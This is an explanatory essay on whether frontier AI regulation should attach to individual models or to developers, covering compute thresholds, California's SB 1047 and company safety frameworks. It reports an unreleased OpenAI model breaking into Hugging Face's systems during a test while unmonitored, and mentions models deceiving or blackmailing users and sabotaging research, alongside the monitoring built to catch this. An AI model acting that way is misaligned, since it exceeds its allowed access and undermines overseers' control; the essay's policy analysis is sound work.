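# Regulating Frontier AI by Model or by Company

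## What a frontier AI rule can attach to

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, government orders and company policies that deal with the most capable general-purpose AI models and the firms that build them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and planning a holiday. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time, though US statutes define them by a numerical threshold. Governments single them out because of a few severe dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that escapes its operators' control. Few firms build frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten.

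The unit of regulation is what a rule for frontier AI firms attaches to. Most early rules attached to the individual model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach them to the large developer instead, and the choice has been in dispute since.

### Models, systems and computing

A *model* is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the architecture that determines how a computer combines them. During training, the developer runs the model over large amounts of text or other data and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The finished model is in effect a file. It does nothing until somebody runs it, and it cannot reach a website or a bank account unless somebody connects it to one. The software that makes such connections is the *scaffold*, which also gives the model instructions, memory, tools and repeated attempts. A model in a scaffold that pursues a task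 over many steps with little human direction is an *agent*. A *system* is the whole working product, made up of one or more models, any surrounding software, and an interface for inputs and outputs.

A holiday company might put a booking assistant on its website using a model it rents from the developer that trained it. The company's engineers write a page of standing instructions (a "system prompt"), connect the model to a database of flights and hotels, and let it make reservations. When a customer asks for a week in Lisbon, the assistant searches the database, compares prices and books a room. The customer sees one product, but it combines the developer's model with the holiday company's system, and the same model may be running in many other companies' products at the same time.

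The computing behind the assistant also has two parts. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and the developer uses it before the model has any customers. *Inference compute* is the computing used to run the finished model, and it grows with the number of customers and with how long the model works on each request. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from inference compute and from "post-training", the later rounds of training that refine a model. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and larger initial training runs.

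Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed of the chips. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip performing 312 trillion operations a second will perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 530,000 chip-weeks to reach 10^26, the figure that recurs throughout US rules, or 10,000 chips running for a little over a year. The total is easy to confuse with the speed. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, describe 10^26 as a number of operations per second.

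The line between model and system is less settled than the definitions above suggest. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". Many were vague about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose defining the model as only the trained parameters and the architecture. Under that definition, the holiday company's standing instructions and flight database are part of the system, however much they affect what the assistant does. Heim and Koessler's definition differs slightly because it counts source code as part of the model.

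Sun and colleagues describe two cases that show why the distinction between a model and the service built on it matters. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model then behind the service. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model, where a remedy aimed at the service could not remove it. In China, a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added elicited the output.

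### The four parts of a rule

The drafter of a frontier AI rule can choose four things more or less separately, though talk of "regulating models" or "regulating companies" tends to conflate them. The *trigger* is the test for whether the rule applies. The *duty-bearer* is whoever must act. The *object* of the duty is what the duty-bearer must examine, report on or protect. The *moment* is when the duty falls due, which may be before training, at release, at regular intervals or after an incident.

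Even under a model-level rule, the duty-bearer is a person or a company, because a model cannot be fined or called to a hearing. A rule is model-level if its trigger or object is an individual model, and entity-level if its trigger or object is the developer as an organization. A rule that has one as its trigger and the other as its object is a hybrid.

Here are two invented examples, which it helps to name.

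The *vetting rule* requires a company that has trained any model with more than 10^26 operations to screen every employee who can access its research secrets, and to report on the screening each year.

Under the testing rule, a company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research last year must test each new model for usefulness in making biological weapons before releasing it.

Under the vetting rule, one fact about one model triggers a duty that applies to the whole firm, including people who never worked on that model. The screening continues even if the firm's next five models are all small. The testing rule covers firms according to their spending, whatever the size of their models, but the testing is done model by model. A firm above the spending line must test even a modest model before release, while a firm that spends $300 million and builds something more dangerous has no duty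 to test it. The vetting rule is therefore model regulation if classified by its trigger and company regulation if classified by what the duty applies to, and the testing rule is the reverse.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for a company trigger, but they accept that a statute could cover any developer with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP and then regulate that developer's risky activities in general. They consider this approach a sensible intermediate step.

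The four parts constrain one another. A duty due before training needs a trigger that can be checked by then, such as planned compute or planned spending, which rules out any test of what the finished model can do. A duty due only at release doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps for its own use. Annual duties suit things that change constantly, such as a firm's security. Duties after an incident depend on how "incident" is defined, and that definition can reopen the choice of which unit to regulate. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the European Union's AI Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, although it also requires providers of the most capable models to report such incidents.

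None of the four parts gives the reason for the rule. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the same institute, starts with the harm that a policy addresses. Triggers and objects should be judged by how well they pick out the sources of that harm. A drafter worried about stolen research secrets may therefore need a different trigger than a drafter worried about what a chatbot tells its users.

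### Rules about uses

The third option is to regulate listed uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, whichever model is used and whoever built it. Much of the EU's AI Act has this form. According to the European Commission's published answers on the Act, an annex lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and systems for those uses must meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. In the United States, *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of state bills from Truth on the Market, found that most of them do not regulate how anyone builds an AI system.

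The main argument for use-based rules is that they regulate AI where it affects people's lives and leave developers free to experiment without licences or technical standards for the underlying technology. The main argument against them at the frontier is that some of the gravest risks arise during training, before there is any use to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that deceives or blackmails its user. Placing a duty on the user would not help, because the user can neither see nor fix the flaw and may be its victim.

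They also argue that use-based rules burden far more people than they appear to. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, loans and other services. They say a business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. This complaint is partly about the bill's loose definition of a "decision", so tighter drafting could address some of it. The point about training is harder to fix through drafting, and it explains why proposals aimed at catastrophic risk have mostly targeted the model or its developer.

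### How the model became the usual unit

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included a short section on the most powerful AI models. It defined "dual-use foundation models" as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so (Federal Register, 2023). A company could argue at length about whether its model fitted that description, so the order also set numerical thresholds. Until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

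A separate threshold covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations *per second*. It applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one, whether or not they had trained a model. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full speed, would complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The four parts of the order's main reporting rule already mixed regulation by model and by company to some extent. The trigger was an actual or planned model, and the duty-bearer was the company developing it or showing an intent to do so. The object included the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and the physical and digital security around the training process and the weights. The moment was continuous, since companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" and cover training they had only planned.

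President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The number remained in use in state legislation, beginning with California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. A new federal order of June 2026 again applies to a class of models, "covered frontier models", but it defines them by their capabilities in cyber operations and relies on voluntary cooperation.

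The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. At the growth rate that Heim and Koessler reported, about fourfold a year, that gap amounts to less than two years of growth in training compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) notes that the American threshold alone determined whether the duties applied to a general-purpose model. In the EU's Act, exceeding the threshold is sufficient but not necessary. A model above 10^25 is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that bring extra duties, but the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute on other grounds.

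Lawmakers had good reasons to like a threshold based on training compute. Bullock and colleagues stress that a rule for a class of products works only if a company can tell whether its product belongs to the class, and that a developer can add up the operations used in training more easily than it can establish that a model poses a serious risk. Heim and Koessler emphasise that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. They add that outsiders, such as the firms that rent out data centres, can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Toner and Fist, in an account of workshops on how to define frontier AI, observed that the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold would automatically spare small developers.

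A company's annual spending has most of the same advantages. Accountants can count it, a firm can forecast it, and a high threshold spares small firms at least as well. But training compute had a closer link to the danger itself. Researchers had found that a model's performance improves predictably with the computing used to train it, a pattern known as scaling laws, and better performance was a plausible sign of greater risk. Bullock and colleagues call training compute a proxy for a proxy, and its advocates did not claim much more for it. Heim and Koessler wanted to use it only as a first filter, to show regulators which models deserve a closer look. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes such thresholds as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and when it appeared in February 2025 no known model had crossed 10^26. The measure's weaknesses became a large part of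 the case for company-level triggers.

The dispute is thus over whether a fact about the model or about the company should trigger a rule, and whether the resulting duties should apply to individual models or to the developer's conduct as a whole. A good answer to either question depends on which dangers each approach covers and misses, and on how much is left to decide now that the laws in force combine the two.

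## The developers' own safety frameworks

The first rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models were those that AI developers set for themselves. In September 2023, a month before President Biden's order, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how the company would assess and limit the gravest risks from its models. Such documents are usually called *safety frameworks*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted one and treats the frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the EU.

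In the basic design, the developer describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon. It tests new models for that capability and promises particular safeguards for any model that has it, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection for the weights. These are model-level rules, though voluntary ones, because each model's safeguards depend on that model's capabilities.

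The frameworks also include duties for the company, and Anthropic's now includes many. A sceptic could therefore object to Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating the developer on the grounds that developers have already taken on such duties. The strength of that objection depends on how firm the duties are.

### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

In the 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic used the term "AI Safety Level" both for groups of safeguards and for the models that needed them. It tested models on a three-month cycle and aimed for a sixfold "buffer", a margin between the model it had tested and the danger threshold. According to the changelog in the 2026 version, in October 2024 the company lengthened the cycle to six months, replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates, and limited the term "AI Safety Level" to the safeguards.

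By then Anthropic had missed some of its own requirements. It disclosed that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It judged the added risk minimal in every case. The three-day delay counted as a breach only because the policy set a numerical deadline, and Anthropic responded by doubling the interval between evaluations. It explained that the short cycle had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. That is plausible, but it also means that the duties easiest to check were among the first to be relaxed.

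Anthropic's protection against theft by its own staff might seem to be a company-wide matter, but it depended on what the company's models could do. Its security standard applied to models past certain thresholds, and in a May 2025 revision the company decided that those thresholds did not call for protection against sophisticated insiders. For the weapons threshold, the concern was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which seemed likelier to result from a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to ignore its restrictions) than from theft by a few employees. For the threshold on automated AI research, the concern was sabotage by the AI itself.

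Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, retained the company's central promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But the tests behind the promise were getting harder to interpret. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

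### What the 2026 rewrite moved to the company

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Four smaller revisions followed, and on 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed the July version, 3.4, as current.

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. Its old promise covered the risk from its own models whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this scenario has not yet happened. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

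This argument is strongest for pauses, because a developer that pauses could lose its place at the frontier. It is weaker for safeguards that a company can maintain without pausing. Anthropic retained an unconditional promise of this kind, to maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

The largest company-level duty in the new policy is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Developers usually publish a "system card" with each new model, but a Risk Report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must describe its safeguards and how well they work, say whether the benefits justify the risks, and explain changes in its practices since the last report. The chief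 executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar dangers, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both individual models and the company. It contains arguments about what particular models can do and how they are likely to behave, and a long appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of AI.

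A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for the company's security, safeguards, policy work and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended). The policy's governance section adds duties towards staff and overseers that apply whichever models the company has.

Several duties still depend on a single model. Anthropic must give evaluation results and describe safeguards for every model in a Risk Report, though it can group similar models. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research.

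Anthropic's promise to hold back a dangerous model now depends on facts about its competitors as well as about the model. Anthropic says it will delay development or deployment, as needed, if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also says it will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. An outside tester with full access to the model therefore couldn't tell whether the promise applied. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information itself and will have to use its best judgement.

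### A threshold that no current model had crossed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows the clearest shift away from the single model. The company reaches it if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a major cause.

Anthropic explains the doubling using *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing with gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a normal year brings three times the computing and a threefold gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled when the company gets about 81-fold growth in a single year. The baseline is the fastest extended progress that Anthropic saw without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.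 In July 2026 the company also excluded cases where AI speeds up research just enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based the finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected of future models. In a system card dated the previous day, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

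In this case, a fact about the developer triggered the plans, and the plans also apply to the developer. Anthropic intends to keep logs of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state. A rule that applied only after a particular model failed a test would not yet have required any of these measures.

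Outsiders find such a trigger harder to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the August report. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and according to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun a test on it, but Anthropic's November finding rests partly on forecasts, and the company's redactions kept METR from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models.

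The policy's wording does not yet fully reflect the shift from models to the company. Anthropic guarantees a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. It is unclear how this guarantee would apply if the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has. Anthropic's plan for the threshold itself includes external review, so the gap may not matter.

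### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, stays closer to the original design. Its main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", each defined as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and tries to test it with the scaffold and inference compute that real users would give it. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, in case a model reaches that level before the next assessment. If a model is at a critical level, staff must write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must accept the safety case before release.

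When the danger is weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google's deployment safeguards cover only external deployment. When the danger is automated AI research or misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), they also cover "high-risk" internal deployments, such as using the model to build Google's security infrastructure.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for automated research, like one of Anthropic's, depends on results across the company. A model reaches it if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, which Google DeepMind may judge from its own research progress. The company expects such acceleration to come more from systems of models built into its workflows than from any model alone. It counts this as a reason against the most costly security for the weights, since someone who stole only the weights would gain less.

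The framework describes the company's general governance in one paragraph, which names no officer or committee. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its new security standard but calls the governance section "thin" and finds little external accountability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also starts from capabilities, in "tracked categories" that include biological and chemical weapons. According to The Decoder, the company uses one report on a new model's capabilities and another on its safeguards to decide whether to approve it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.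 The designation required stronger safeguards, which is how a model-level rule should work.

It had worked less well earlier that summer, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because, according to the chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Precautions that depend on a model's assessed capability fail when the assessment is too low.

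OpenAI responded by requiring new monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The system checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% more computing. The requirement still depends on a model's capability, but it now also covers training. In August OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building.

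### Sorting the duties by unit

Most kinds of duty in the three frameworks are tied to either the model or the company, but some are tied to both. The table sorts the main kinds by what triggers them and what they cover.

| Duty | Unit | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers and committees | Company, though much of their work is deciding about models | Anthropic keeps a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind refers only to an "appropriate governance function". |
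| Board review | Company | Anthropic sends every Risk Report to its board. At Google DeepMind, corporate governance bodies review new versions of the framework. |
| Security of weights | Hybrid: a model's capability sets the level, but many measures cover the firm | Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical capability. Anthropic adds company-wide security research. |
| Internal deployment | Model | Google DeepMind reviews high-risk internal uses of models past certain thresholds. Anthropic reports on internal models that add significant risk. |
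| Staff reporting channels | Company | Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and bars retaliation. Google DeepMind mentions escalation procedures in general terms. |
| Changes to the framework | Company | Anthropic needs its board's approval and must publish a log of changes. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year. |

The security row resembles the hypothetical vetting rule described earlier. For a model with dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, Google DeepMind recommends a security level that may include background checks on staff with sensitive access and a dedicated team for insider threats. One model's test result can therefore affect how the company treats its employees.

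*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an account of OpenAI's 2023 framework, describes an advisory group whose members the chief executive appoints for a year, with the board at the top of the hierarchy. The group is a permanent part of the company, but its task was to review another team's findings about models. A rule requiring every large developer to have such a group would impose an entity-level duty, but the group would still review individual models.

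Governments had asked for some company-level duties in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) called the commitments an important step towards common standards. Much of the text follows the threshold design, including a promise not to develop or deploy a model or system if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. At the company level, signatories agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep their promises, and to keep their internal governance under review. They also agreed to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risk. The commitments don't prescribe a particular officer, committee or reporting channel, so Google DeepMind's single paragraph and Anthropic's eight numbered governance measures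 are both possible responses.

### How firm the company-level duties are

Some of Anthropic's company-level duties are specific enough to check. It must have at least two recipients for staff reports of non-compliance, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It must update the board on these reports every quarter. About once a year, it must also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though the review does not cover whether Anthropic's decisions were good.

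The Roadmap goals can be specific too. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. However, Anthropic itself judged the result, and in the policy it describes Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

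Other duties read more like statements of intent. Anthropic will "work toward" regular external review of its Risk Reports. Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined", without saying whose they are. It may also go ahead without meeting its own recommended security levels if it judges its existing security adequate on other grounds, for example because rivals protect similar models no better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, credits the framework with prominent coverage of misalignment during internal deployment, but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

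Even a precise duty binds a company only until the company changes it, as Anthropic did in July 2026. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Version 3.4 of its policy guarantees the unredacted reports to only at least 200 employees, and the rest of that group get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is both important to the risk assessment and so sensitive that fewer people should see it, especially as the company grows. That is a reasonable security concern, but the policy also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and the change reduced the number who can do so. Anthropic followed its procedure, under which the board approves amendments after consulting the Trust. The policy does not require public notice before an amendment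 takes effect, and nobody outside the company can veto one.

Developers also take company-level steps that their frameworks do not require. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside organisations would work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic has begun a similar arrangement. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise.

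Only the laws that now require frameworks can give them legal force, and the companies have written separate documents to comply with those laws. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover California's law and the EU's code of practice, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

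## California's SB 1047 and the training compute threshold

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco that would have made safety frameworks compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill based a developer's duties on how much computing was used to train a particular model, which makes it the clearest American example of a model-level trigger. Models released since the veto provide a good deal of evidence on how well such a trigger would have worked.

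### The bill and the veto

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, critics most often complained that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover far more than frontier models. An amendment added the requirement that the training compute also cost at least $100 million. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million when the law took effect and prices then halved, the effective threshold would double to 2 × 10^26 operations without any change to the statute. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill also covered modified versions of such models if a third party had spent $10 million or more on the changes.

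The developer of a covered model would have had to submit a safety plan explaining how it would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have owed a duty of reasonable care to avoid those harms, and the attorney general could have sought damages if a breach led to one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the developer would also have had to be able to turn off any model under its direct control. The law firm ZwillGen lists other requirements in SB 1047 that California left out of SB 53, the narrower law it passed a year later. They include safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and penalties set as a percentage of computing cost.

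Most of these duties were both triggered by the model and applied to it, and even the penalties rose with the cost of computing. The whistleblower protections covered more of the company's own conduct. According to the bill's official digest, as reproduced by LegiPlex, the bill barred developers from retaliating against employees who told the state about violations or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also provided for a state Board of Frontier Models and for regulations updating the definition of a covered model every year, the first of them due by 1 January 2027.

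In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom objected to the bill's trigger, writing that the key question is whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in high-risk settings or makes critical decisions. That second complaint is an argument for use-based rules, and it fits the bill's purpose poorly, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not a hospital or a power company has installed it. The complaint about small models is more serious, because it concerns the harms that the bill aimed to prevent.

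Wiener still thinks the veto of SB 1047 was a mistake. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. SB 1047 might have covered the breach, but only if the model OpenAI was testing had met both its compute and cost thresholds.

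### How to count to 10^26

For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A developer that trains 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens therefore uses

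6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is 4% under the threshold. If it then spends another 10% on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success, the total is 1.056 × 10^26 and the model is over.

When compute thresholds first appeared, post-training usually used too little compute to matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the standard view then was that about 99% of the training budget went to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to rise. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list several harder questions that reinforcement learning raised about which compute to count. The answers could determine whether a model that used 9.6 × 10^25 operations before reinforcement learning crosses a threshold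 of 10^26.

Developers increasingly train on *synthetic data*, text that another model has written. Suppose an older model, also with 400 billion parameters, wrote 6 trillion of the 40 trillion tokens. Generating text takes only the two forward operations per parameter, so those tokens took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 operations. If the law counts these operations, the new model's total is 1.008 × 10^26 and the model is covered. If the developer discarded half of what the older model wrote and the law counts that half too, the total is higher still.

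A developer whose training run fails at the 60% mark might restart it from a copy saved at 50% and repeat a tenth of the work. Counting the repeated work would again put the model at 1.056 × 10^26. The same question arises when a developer tries a new training technique on a model and sees no improvement. SB 1047 used one number both to stand in for what a model can do and to identify developers with large resources. Wasted work should be left out for the first purpose, since it did not improve the model, but there is no reason to leave it out for the second.

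The threshold would be harder to apply to a model that keeps learning after release. If all the computing used to run the model counted, customers putting a trillion tokens a day through the 400-billion-parameter model would add 8 × 10^23 operations a day. The model would then cross the threshold within a week of release, however little it had learned. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a definition might have to reflect how densely the model's weights change during use compared with initial training, but they doubt that a statute could define that distinction clearly.

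Their last case is a model that another model helped to design. A developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient architecture, then trains a new model on that architecture with far fewer than 10^26 operations. A law could cover the new model because a covered model helped to design it. The law would then need a rule for cases where human researchers did much of the work, and another for the new model's own descendants. Once a company uses AI throughout its research, a broad version of this rule would cover everything the company trains, and coverage would no longer meaningfully depend on the individual model.

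Operations also differ in precision. Chips can use eight binary digits per number, for example, where they once used sixteen. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that older chips usually perform twice as many operations at the lower precision and that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. A developer that switches to lower precision can do the same number of operations for less money. Under SB 1047, this could have brought a model's training cost below the $100 million condition without changing its operation count.

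Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that all these questions have answers, and the European Commission has published some for the EU. But they worry that several answers are reasonable, so two states could adopt the same threshold and disagree about which models are over it. Developers could also count compute in ways that keep their models just under the threshold, and regulators might respond with audits of training records that don't improve safety. How much this matters depends on how many models are near the threshold. Most of the choices above change the total by 5 or 10%, which wouldn't move a model at 3 × 10^26 or 2 × 10^25 across the threshold, but the choices about ancestry and learning after release could each change it by a factor of ten.

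### Small models and cheaper training

In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1, models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o1 improved with the computing it used on each question, whereas many people had expected OpenAI's next step to be a much larger model than GPT-4. It did much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that people disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but that it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, a far smaller model that still outperformed many frontier models in those subjects. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both. The gains in coding were relevant to the bill's purpose because coding ability affects the risk of cyberattacks.

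*Distillation* makes training compute a poorer measure of capability. A developer has a large model generate answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens to train a 30-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model takes 1.8 × 10^23 operations, and generating the tokens takes about 8 × 10^23. Even if the law counts both, the total is roughly 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter model, distilled from its much larger R1, beat o1-mini on several benchmarks.

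Training methods also improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The compute needed would fall below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months.

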